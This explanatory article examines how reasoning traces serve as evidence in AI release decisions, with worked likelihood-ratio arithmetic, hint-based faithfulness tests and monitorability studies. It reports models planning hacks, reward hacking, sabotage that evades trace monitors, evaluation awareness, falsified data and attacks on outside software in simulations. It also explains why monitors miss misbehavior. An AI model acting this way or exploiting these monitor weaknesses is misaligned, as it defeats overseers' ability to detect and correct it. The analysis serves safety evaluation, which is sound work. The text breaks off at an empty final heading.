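# Reasoning traces as evidence in decisions to release AI models: why visible misbehavior counts for more than a clean trace

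## Reasoning traces, release decisions and the arithmetic of evidence

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. Developers make one by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The text the model writes before and between its answers or actions is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

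Before a developer releases a model that produces reasoning traces, people and other AI models read many of the traces for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a test or get around a security restriction. Sometimes they find an explicit plan, but far more often they find nothing and have to decide how strongly that counts as evidence that the model behaves well.

Misbehavior written down in a reasoning trace is usually strong evidence of a problem, but a trace without any is usually only weak evidence of safety, because models often leave out what influenced them. This imbalance follows from two error rates that evaluators can try to measure, and it could shrink or reverse if those rates were different.

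### What a trace contains and who reads it

A trace can contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave, because reinforcement learning typically rewards the final result and puts no direct pressure on the text that led to it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several outside institutes. They cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so.

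Reasoning can appear in a trace out of necessity, because the model needs the text as working memory to do the task, or out of propensity, because the model tends to write its steps down even when it doesn't need to. That tendency can lapse, so a monitor that relies on it isn't guaranteed to work. Evaluators therefore also measure what a model can do when they prevent it from writing a trace. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September 2026, this ability was much greater than in earlier models.

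Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace describes what produced the answer or action. A common test is to plant something that demonstrably influences the model, such as a hint at the answer, and measure the reveal rate, the share of cases in which the trace mentions it.

A monitor reads a trace and reports any misbehavior it finds. It may be a person, but at the scale of modern testing it is mostly a second AI model. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. A trace is flagged if the monitor reports misbehavior and clean if it reports none. OpenAI tested one monitor that reads only the reasoning, one that reads only the actions and outputs, and one that reads everything, which is the version it runs in production. Monitorability is how well a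 monitor can tell what the monitored model is doing from its trace, its actions or both.

In one check before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff in a simulated workspace. A monitor then judged the results, largely from the reasoning. It checked in particular for conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations (fewer than 0.1%) at that level of severity or above, and 73 of the predecessor's.

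Developers have reasons to keep raw traces from the public, but they let some outsiders read them by agreement. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention that rivals could train their own models on the traces and that the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer omits. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces. Access before a release can be much more limited. Apollo Research, another evaluator, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. In 41% to 51% of samples at the two reasoning settings that OpenAI lists, the model wrote that it might be undergoing a test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness,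 makes good behavior harder to interpret. Because it was so common and the testing period was so short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

### What the decision asks

Before releasing a model, decision-makers must judge whether it is safe enough for a particular use, with particular users and safeguards, which is a narrower question than whether it is safe in general. One way to answer it is with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and then it goes to whoever decides on the release, such as a board or regulator. The nuclear power and aviation industries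 have used safety cases for decades. The burden of proof is on the developer, so reviewers assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

A frontier safety framework sets out which risks a developer tests for in all its most advanced models, and what must be true before it trains or releases one. A safety case covers a single system, and it also has to justify the framework's rules, because a developer can follow them fully and still release something dangerous if they are too lax.

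"Safe enough" can be defined as a numerical limit on risk. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a far stricter limit, a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. No one has adopted either figure as a standard, but they show how far a piece of evidence may have to move a decision-maker who starts out unsure.

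Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments into four kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control case, the developer argues that the system could not cause one given the monitoring and other restrictions around it. In a trustworthiness case, the developer accepts that the system could cause serious harm but presents evidence that the system will reliably behave as intended. In a deference case, people rely on credible AI advisors' judgment that the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these kinds of argument in order as models became more capable.

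Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, explains that trace evidence is used mainly in safety cases based on control or trustworthiness. In a control case, a monitor reads traces during deployment and stops the model if the model writes about something dangerous. In a trustworthiness case, testers try to provoke bad tendencies before release and look for them in the traces. Finding none becomes the argument for release. Both uses treat the absence of certain thoughts from the text as strong evidence that the model does not have them. Schulz doubts that this is justified, because considerations that a trace never mentions can determine an answer, and the reasons it does give can be an afterthought. This is a problem for the developer, whose argument for release depends on clean traces being strong evidence.

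### Why misses are common

Korbak and colleagues give the standard statement of the problem when they describe the limits of their own proposal. They write that when a task does not require thinking aloud, monitoring can detect some misbehavior but "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety". Their reason is that a model computes in its activations, the internal numerical states that produce each word, so the visible text can look benign if the harmful part of the reasoning fits there.

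That passage explains why a clean trace is weak evidence. A flagged trace is strong evidence only if monitors seldom flag harmless runs, which the passage does not establish. A monitor that flagged every mention of a password would catch plenty of misbehavior, but its flags would be very weak evidence because it would also flag many harmless runs.

The detection rate, *r*, is the share of misbehaving cases that the monitor flags (also called recall or the true positive rate). The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

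Several conditions must hold for *r* to be high. Davies and Bearman describe trace monitoring as a chain of five: the trace must exist and the model must need it for complex reasoning; the text must be readable; it must be faithful; the monitor must catch the harm in it; and reading it must add something to what the actions already show. If any of the first four fails, a misbehaving run can look clean to the monitor. Suppose that, of 100 misbehaving runs, 40 have traces that reveal the misbehavior, and a monitor reading only the trace notices 25 of those 40. The reveal rate is 40%, but the monitor's detection rate is 25%. A reveal rate is therefore not a detection rate, even when the test that produced it resembles the behavior at issue.

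A monitor can also miss harmful actions that a model describes openly, if the model presents them as justified. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), an inquiry into how an Anthropic model acted during a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), refers to a separate incident in which Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably not have flagged the model's actions. The model had written down invalid reasoning that presented the actions as justified, and the monitor would have accepted it.

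### The two likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how many times likelier an observation is if the model misbehaves than if it does not. It is the natural measure of how much the observation is worth, because of the way Bayes' theorem works when one writes it in odds:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises suspicion, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

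For a flag, the chance of the observation is *r* if the model misbehaved and *f* if it did not. For a clean verdict the chances are whatever remains, 1 − *r* and 1 − *f*. Hence:

- likelihood ratio of a flag = *r* / *f*
- likelihood ratio of a clean verdict = (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*)

Suppose an illustrative monitor flags 25% of runs in which the model misbehaved (*r*) and 1% of runs in which it did not (*f*). Before reading anything, an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model misbehaved in a given run. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 25, so it raises the odds of misbehavior from 1:9 to 25:9, a probability of about 74%. A clean verdict has a ratio of 0.75 / 0.99, or about 0.76, so it lowers the probability only to about 7.8%.

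Counting cases gives the same result. Among 1,000 such runs, 100 involve misbehavior and 900 do not. The monitor flags 25 of the 100 and 9 of the 900, so 25 of its 34 flags are correct. It passes the other 966 runs, 75 of which involve misbehavior. A clean verdict therefore lowers the probability of misbehavior only from one in ten to about one in thirteen.

The ratio of a clean verdict can never fall below 1 − *r*, because 1 − *f* can never exceed 1. With a detection rate of 25%, a clean verdict can cut the odds by at most a quarter, however low the false-alarm rate. The ratio of a flag has no corresponding upper limit. If the false-alarm rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, the ratio of a flag rises from 25 to 250, while that of a clean verdict moves from 0.758 to 0.751. Reducing false alarms therefore makes flags more persuasive but has almost no effect on the value of clean traces as evidence,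 which only a better detection rate can improve.

The result also depends on the starting probability. If the evaluator begins at 0.1% instead of 10%, the same flag, with the same ratio of 25, raises the probability to only about 2.4%, so the hypothesis remains unlikely despite strong evidence for it.

### When the asymmetry reverses

The asymmetry does not hold for every monitor. A monitor with *r* = 99% and *f* = 20% catches nearly everything but also raises many false alarms, so its clean verdicts are much stronger evidence than its flags. From the same 10% start, a flag raises the probability to only about 35%, while a clean verdict lowers it to about 0.14%.

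| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio of a flag | 10% becomes, after a flag | Ratio of a clean verdict | 10% becomes, after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 25 | 74% | 0.76 | 7.8% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 91% | 0.10 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 20% | 4.95 | 35% | 0.0125 | 0.14% |

For any monitor that does better than chance (*r* greater than *f*), a flag multiplies the odds by more than a clean verdict divides them exactly when *r* + *f* is less than 1, meaning that the miss rate is higher than the false-alarm rate. Clean verdicts can still be useful evidence in that case. The monitor with a 90% detection rate meets this condition, and its clean verdicts still cut the odds tenfold. The usual warning about clean traces therefore depends on the detection rate actually being low, and it would lose much of its force if someone demonstrated a high one for the behavior at issue.

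Some monitors accept more false alarms in order to catch more. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a four-layer system that OpenAI made public in October 2026. The first layer consists of small classifiers that look at the model's internal activity, not its text, and OpenAI set them to catch as many risks as possible even if that meant false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the reasoning and tool use in whatever they flag, and an investigating agent examines what the reviewer flags. It makes sense to put the over-sensitive stage first, because its flags lead only to a second look, while what it passes mostly gets no further reading. OpenAI still sends a random 5% of the passed activity on for review, to find out what the classifiers missed. A high false-alarm rate can also be tolerable when the remedy is easy, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of a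 developer who can simply have the model try again.

Readers therefore need more than one rate to judge a published result. If a monitor flags 90% of misbehaving runs but also 90% of harmless runs, both ratios equal 1 and its verdicts carry no information. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to provoke harmful output. If an attack succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its success is no evidence of which kind was attacked.

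Scores that combine the two rates guard against this, but they don't show which verdict is more informative. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a common one, the g-mean², which is 0 for a monitor that always flags or never flags. In its simplest form, the score is the detection rate multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate. The monitor with a 25% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate gets 0.25 × 0.99, or about 0.25. A monitor with a 99% detection rate and a 75% false-alarm rate gets the same score, 0.99 × 0.25. From a 10% starting probability, a flag from this second monitor raises the probability only to about 13%, while a clean verdict lowers it to about 0.4%. The clean verdict is therefore the more informative one from the second monitor, whereas the flag is from the first, so a reader who wants to weigh a trace needs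 both rates separately.

### One run and the whole model

So far the claim in question has been that the model misbehaved in a particular run. Release decisions concern the model as a whole, which will perform an enormous number of future runs, and evidence about one run does not carry over unchanged to the model.

The simplest example is the claim that a model never behaves in a certain way. One confirmed case refutes this claim, but no number of clean runs can prove it, because the next run may be the exception.

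A flag is weak evidence about the model until someone confirms it. Suppose that the worrying kind of model misbehaves in one run out of 100, and that the alternative is a model that never does. A monitor that flags 25% of misbehaving runs and 1% of harmless ones will flag a single run of the worrying model with probability 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.24%, and a run of the harmless model with probability 1%. An unconfirmed flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.24, because about four in five of the worrying model's flags would be false alarms. A clean verdict on one run has a ratio of 0.998, so it is almost no evidence. To confirm a flag, someone has to read the flagged run, compare the reasoning with the actions, and preferably reproduce the behavior.

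Kaur compares two hypotheses: that some way of prompting a model can produce a harmful output, and that no way can. If the procedure that reproduced the output has a 1% chance of being mistaken, the finding has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of the first hypothesis. If the output is rare, a test that finds nothing has a ratio of about 1, however large the test is.

Many release claims are milder than "never", however, and clean results are more useful for testing those. Kaur calculates that, in a test of 520 prompts, no harmful outputs would be stronger evidence for a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% than exactly one would be. A single failure would still favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average. Clean results can therefore be strong evidence when harm, if present, would be frequent. For a rate of 0.1% against 0.05%, the clean test multiplies the odds of the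 higher rate by only 0.77, while a single failure multiplies them by 1.54. These figures cover only harm that the scoring detects. If a monitor misses three cases in four, the visible rate is a quarter of the true rate, and many more clean runs are needed to support the same conclusion.

OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra includes a clean result that did not generalise. In one test, the company gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that this did not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, and UK AISI's results in the same report support this caution. In a different simulation, where internet access appeared to be on by accident, Astra took malicious actions, including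 attacks on outside software projects, in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Astra often wrote that the environment might be a simulation, but the trace alone cannot establish that it attacked only because it had worked out that nothing was real. UK AISI accepts that the evidence would be notably weaker if this were the reason. However, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* found that models say they might be in a simulation even when the evidence in front of them does not justify it, and recommends that evaluators keep treating the misbehavior as important evidence of an alignment failure.

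Small tests often miss rare behavior. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, a tester who could detect every falsification would still have an 84% chance of seeing none in 100 runs. Other failures appear only when a model does a kind of work that nobody tested. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it gave staff limited access to a model built for very long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access until it had built new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

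## Choosing a measured faithfulness rate

An evaluator needs a detection rate to work out how much weight to give a clean trace, and published rates run from under 2% to more than 99%. They differ this much mainly because researchers measured different things. Some checked whether a trace mentions a nudge that changed the answer, while others checked whether a second model could tell from the trace that something was wrong. An evaluator who picks the wrong rate can misjudge the weight of a clean trace by a factor of more than a hundred.

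### How a hint test produces a reveal rate

Most of the low figures come from hint tests. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model keeps its old answer, the researcher drops the case, because the hint had no visible influence for a trace to report. If the model switches to C, the researcher keeps the case, and a judge (usually another AI model) reads the trace to see whether it mentions the hint as a factor. The result is a fraction:

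reveal rate = switched cases in which the trace mentions the hint / all switched cases

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models on 498 questions, with and without hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports that one judge found the trace acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases, a reveal rate of 69.7%.

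The fraction covers only the runs in which the hint worked, which can be few and unusual. In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time. Newer models ignore hints so often that the test has become less useful, according to *Value Leakage* (2026). Anthropic stopped reporting the test in later system cards and relied on qualitative audits of behavior, while OpenAI kept hint-based tests in its cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

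The fraction also includes no harmless cases, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Without that rate, readers can't work out how strongly a flag indicates misbehavior.

Models sometimes switch answers by chance. METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 hard science questions twice without any hint, and of the 52 that the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the right answers, a hint test would have counted those 16 as hidden influence. If 100 answers switch, 30 of them by chance, and the trace mentions the hint in 35 of the other 70, the true reveal rate is 50%, but the test would measure 35%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this error by hinting at wrong answers to open-ended questions that the model otherwise gets right, since a model will seldom give that particular wrong answer by chance.

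### Why DeepSeek R1 scores 39%, 75% and 95%

Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before developers began training models specifically to reason. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written explanations systematically omitted the pattern. When the bias pointed to wrong answers, the models often wrote plausible arguments for them, and accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%.

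Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the same idea on reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it affected the answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Young and others have since used these figures as a baseline. Traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it. In a second experiment, the Anthropic team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often invented justifications for those answers, as the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) recounts, and Young reports that under 2% of the traces mentioned using the hint.

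Young's own results are much higher. Under the strictest judge, the 12 models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%. A more lenient procedure gave DeepSeek R1 94.8% on the same traces. The Anthropic figure isn't directly comparable because it comes from a different prompt and a different version of the model.

Young applied three judging methods to all 10,276 switched cases. A list of 38 text patterns found the hint in 74.4% of the traces. The same list, with a panel of three AI models voting on whatever it missed, found it in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the hint served as a reason for the answer in 69.7%. The panel method and Claude differed little on hints that revealed the grading rule (80.6% against 77.7%) but widely on hints in which someone suggests an answer (97.3% against 53.9%). For hints of the second kind, the panel method accepted 883 traces that Claude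 rejected, while Claude accepted only two that the panel method rejected. The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the panel method and seventh by Claude's.

These traces usually mention the suggestion, but the judges disagree about whether the model admits to relying on it. Someone who wants an explanation of the answer needs the stricter standard, which requires that admission. A bare mention may be enough for a monitor, because it shows where to look. To interpret a published reveal rate, a reader therefore needs to know which instruction the judge received. The rate also depends on which text was checked. In Young's keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces contained an acknowledgment of the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did, so a rate for traces does little to help an evaluator who sees only the answers.

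### The dispute over what a low rate means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025; presented at ACL in July 2026) objects to calling a trace unfaithful because it omits a hint. A model takes a very large number of internal steps to reach an answer, and a few paragraphs of text can't list everything that influenced it. A trace may therefore be incomplete but accurate in what it includes.

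They first reproduced the familiar result with three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. In at least 80% of the switched cases, the trace left out the hint. They then put these rejected traces through two other tests. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would mean that the model had been using the text. It changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for 60% in one. In the other, they made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and counted a trace as faithful if unlearning any step changed the answer. For one model, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the rejected traces passed this test with every set of questions and every kind of hint.

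Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written text. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, given a question and a trace. On average over the questions:

- direct effect = *p*(hinted question, original trace) − *p*(original question, original trace)
- indirect effect = *p*(original question, trace written under the hint) − *p*(original question, original trace)

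The indirect effect measures the influence of the trace alone, because the model is given the trace that the hint produced but not the hint itself. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention the professor. The argument in a trace can move the model toward option C without showing the reader why it favors C.

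In a further experiment, they sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 traces, this chance was nearly 90% for gemma-3-4b and below 50% for the other two models. It barely rose with more traces when the hint was hidden in metadata or in a visual mark beside the right option. Repeated sampling is useful to a tester who can run one scenario many times before release, provided the model sometimes mentions that kind of influence, but it doesn't help a monitor that reads a single trace during deployment.

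These results have two weaknesses. The first is that only 36% of the mentions the AI judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. It agreed with human annotators 80% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when most traces contain no mention. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests on traces that did not contain even the words of the hint, and the findings held. The second weakness is that the alternative tests have their own problems, which the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes well.

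The post discusses experiments in which researchers alter a trace and check whether the answer changes to match. Suppose they ask which language people mostly speak in Paris and edit the model's trace to say that everyone in France speaks Italian. A model that still answers "French" counts as unfaithful, although it has only avoided repeating a falsehood. Similarly, replacing a trace with dots will not change the answer to an easy question, so an accurate trace can fail the test. The post also argues that people leave out influences when they explain their decisions, and that nobody should expect more of a model. Its author later withdrew the post's account of Turpin and colleagues' experiment but kept the general conclusion.

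High reveal rates need the same caution as low ones. A model that reports every planted hint may still omit other causes, as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out, and most of the causes that matter are not planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives an example without a hint. When asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, a model chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its trace attributed the choice to the show's fame, which was not the actual cause.

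Much of this disagreement is about whether a trace explains an answer, which matters less to a monitor. If the danger is the hidden influence itself, a trace that omits it counts as a miss, whether the trace is called unfaithful or incomplete. But a trace can still reveal a plan that the model has to work out in writing, even if it omits what prompted the plan.

METR tried to separate these situations in a 2025 study. The three Anthropic hints that it retested were simple enough for the models to read off the answer without writing anything, so there was no strong reason to expect the hint in the trace. METR wrote 131 clues that ranged from this level up to small puzzles. One was an email exchange in which the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser. METR attached the clues to mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept only the problems that the model had failed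 ten times out of ten, so a model that then got the answer right had almost certainly used the clue. METR also measured how often each model could solve a clue without writing, and treated a clue as needing a trace if the model managed this at most 1% of the time.

METR judged the traces by a strict standard, which required the model to acknowledge the clue in its trace, and a relaxed one, which required only that the trace contain every major step from the clue to the answer. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", the model might claim in its trace to have dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. That trace fails the strict standard because the model invented the dream, but passes the relaxed one because it includes all the arithmetic. In 21,272 runs with clues that needed a trace, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. Under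 the strict standard, the models were unreliable even on complex clues.

METR then gave the traces to a detector, OpenAI's o3 model, which saw the problem, the trace and the output but not the prompt with the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 3.8% of the runs that did not. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a run used the clue by about 26, while a clean verdict divides them by about 137, so here, unlike in the usual case, a clean verdict is stronger evidence than a flag. Detection averaged 99% even for the simplest clues, which the models often failed to mention. The likely reason is that an answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a real derivation. The detector would not have this advantage with a behavior whose honest and dishonest versions look alike in the text.

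METR calls clue use a strained stand-in for dangerous behavior. It had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably. The clean comparison runs also came from easier problems with different prompts, so the detector may have picked up on those differences. Red-teamers spent 119 hours trying to make the models disguise their traces and failed to beat the detector, but they only used prompts, and METR does not rule out that training could succeed. The false-alarm rate was also unstable. It was 0.05% on the runs METR used to develop the detector, and at that rate a flag would multiply the odds that the model used a clue by about 2,000. On new and more varied runs, the factor fell to 26.

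A correct answer does not guarantee a sound trace. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained very small models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems, in which a program can check every written step. The training problems had up to 15 operations and the test problems had up to 23. The models answered 58% of the hardest problems correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers came with an invalid trace. Over half of the invalid traces had correct grammar and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity, sometimes one that happened to have the same value as the right one. Some of the correct answers may be luck, since always answering zero would be correct about 15% of the time.

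Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces from other problems. These models still answered 82% of problems in the familiar range, mostly the short ones, but did no better than answering zero on longer problems. This fits METR's view that a model can do easy tasks without its trace but needs it for hard ones. Another result complicates that view. Models trained on traces with 10% scrambling got 60% of the hardest problems right, slightly more than models with clean training, although none of their traces passed the check. A model can therefore depend on its written work even when that work is not a valid argument that a reader could follow. The study does not measure faithfulness, because an invalid trace may exactly record a faulty calculation. Its models are also small and may not resemble commercial ones. The finding most likely to apply to other models is that answers and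 traces agreed almost perfectly on familiar problems but diverged on unfamiliar ones.

### OpenAI's three kinds of test and their combined score

OpenAI's recent system cards measure monitorability with a suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. The suite tests whether a monitor can answer a specific question about what the model did, which is easier to check than whether the trace is a true account of the computation. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* measures both faithfulness and monitorability. For faithfulness, a second model tries to predict how the first would answer an altered question, with and without access to the first model's trace. For monitorability, a monitor reads the trace and tries to detect something that changed the answer.

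OpenAI uses three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, testers change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer. This is a hint test with harmless cases added, so it can show false alarms.
- In a process test, the model works on a task with few valid routes to a solution, such as a problem that yields only to certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which borrows the suite, reports only a detection rate for these tests.
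- In an outcome-property test, a grader establishes some fact about the result, such as whether the model's code cheats its way past the checks, and the monitor has to infer that fact. This kind comes closest to what a release decision is about.

OpenAI summarises performance with the g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines its basic form as the detection rate multiplied by the true negative rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor passes. A monitor whose flags prove misbehavior can therefore score the same as one whose clean verdicts rule it out. If the first flags half of the misbehaving runs and no harmless ones, it scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The second also scores 0.5 if it flags every misbehaving run and half of the harmless ones (1 × 0.5).

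Intervention tests use a more complicated version. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), the score combines the detection rate with the geometric mean of two true negative rates (the square root of their product), so a reader needs all three numbers to interpret it. The detection rate also needs an adjustment, such as the one described in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), because some models would have given the target answer without the hint. Suppose a model gives the target answer in 20% of runs without the hint and in 50% of runs with it. The hint then accounts for at least 30 of every 50 target answers given with it, or 60%. If the monitor flags 45% of those 50 answers, the adjusted rate is 0.45 / 0.6, or 75%.

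This accounts for the chance switches that distort simple hint tests, but the result is a best case because it assumes that every flag fell on an answer the hint caused, and that the hint caused only the minimum number of answers. The true detection rate could be well below 75%.

Random variation can also make a useless hint look effective. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), another developer's account of its own model, testers sampled 30 responses to each prompt with the intervention and 30 without. They used some of the responses to choose problems on which the intervention seemed to work, and scored the monitor on others. Using the same responses for both steps would have favored problems in which noise exaggerated the effect. OpenAI filters its results in a similar way. It also withholds results based on too little data, but the minimum for outcome-property tests is only three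 positive cases. With three cases, a detection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a reader should ask for the counts as well as the rates.

### Matching the rate to the risk

A measured rate is useful for a release decision if the test resembled the situation the decision is about, most importantly in the behavior tested. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Anyone who applied either rate to the other kind of hint would be badly misled.

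A similar problem affects tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. Researchers usually provoke it by planting a cue in the prompt, as *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) observes. The paper shows that training on a flawed reward makes traces less revealing, even if the reward depends only on the output. A faithfulness rate measured with planted cues may therefore be too high for a model that learned to reward hack in training.

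Difficulty has to match too, and it depends on the model. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most needed to write out their work to multiply long numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did. gpt-oss-120b needed to write out its work for some deductive puzzles that most of the models could solve without doing so. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model needs a trace for a task because an older model or a person would. The evaluator has to measure what the model that the developer wants to release can do without one.

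Trace length also affects the result. In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did better when models wrote more, and GPT-6 Astra's short traces account for most of its lower score. If customers will mostly use a model at a medium reasoning setting, a detection rate measured at the highest setting is probably higher than the rate in actual use.

The test should use the same monitor that will be used in practice, and the monitor should see the same material. Exame reports a UK AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behavior. It missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full traces. An evaluator who assumed that more text always helps would have badly overestimated this monitor. OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. UK AISI warns that models from the same family may have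 the same blind spots.

A rate can also go out of date when the developer changes the model. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek R1 and 89.9% for the later DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, using the same judge and questions. The rate can also fall, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Across Young's 12 models, family and training method predicted the reveal rate better than size did, so similar size is not a good reason to use another model's figure.

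Using a mismatched rate can lead to a large error. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model misbehaved in a run, the monitor's false-alarm rate is 3.8%, and the trace is clean. If the evaluator uses Anthropic's 25% as the detection rate, the probability of misbehavior falls only to about 8%. With METR's 99.3%, it falls to about 0.08%.

The 25% figure is wrong for a long act of sabotage that the model cannot plan without writing. It comes from nudges that a model can follow without writing about them, and an evaluator who used it would dismiss clean traces that could be strong evidence. The opposite mistake, applying the 99.3% figure to behavior that may leave no sign in a trace, is more dangerous for a release. METR's examples of such behavior include letting a protected characteristic affect the review of a résumé and acting slightly differently during a test. An evaluator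 who made this mistake would report a risk of 0.08% when the evidence supported something closer to 8%.

However, neither figure comes from a test of sabotage, and the models in METR's study date from 2025. OpenAI's sabotage tests are a better match for that risk, and GPT-6 Astra evaded trace-only monitors in those tests much more often than its predecessor did. If nobody has tested the behavior at issue, an evaluator can do the calculation twice, with the lowest and the highest detection rates that seem plausible. The choice of rate doesn't matter if both results lead to the same decision. Otherwise, someone has to measure the rate for that behavior, because more clean traces wouldn't settle how much evidence each one provides.

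## Weighing a trace that shows misbehavior

The weight of a flagged trace depends mostly on how often harmless runs produce text that looks the same. An honest model will sometimes mention cheating, but it will rarely write out a plan to cheat and then carry it out. Suppose a misbehaving model does this in one run out of five, and a reader mistakenly sees such a plan in one harmless run out of 10,000. Finding such a plan then multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 2,000, even though the reader would miss four out of five misbehaving runs.

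### What the text adds to the actions

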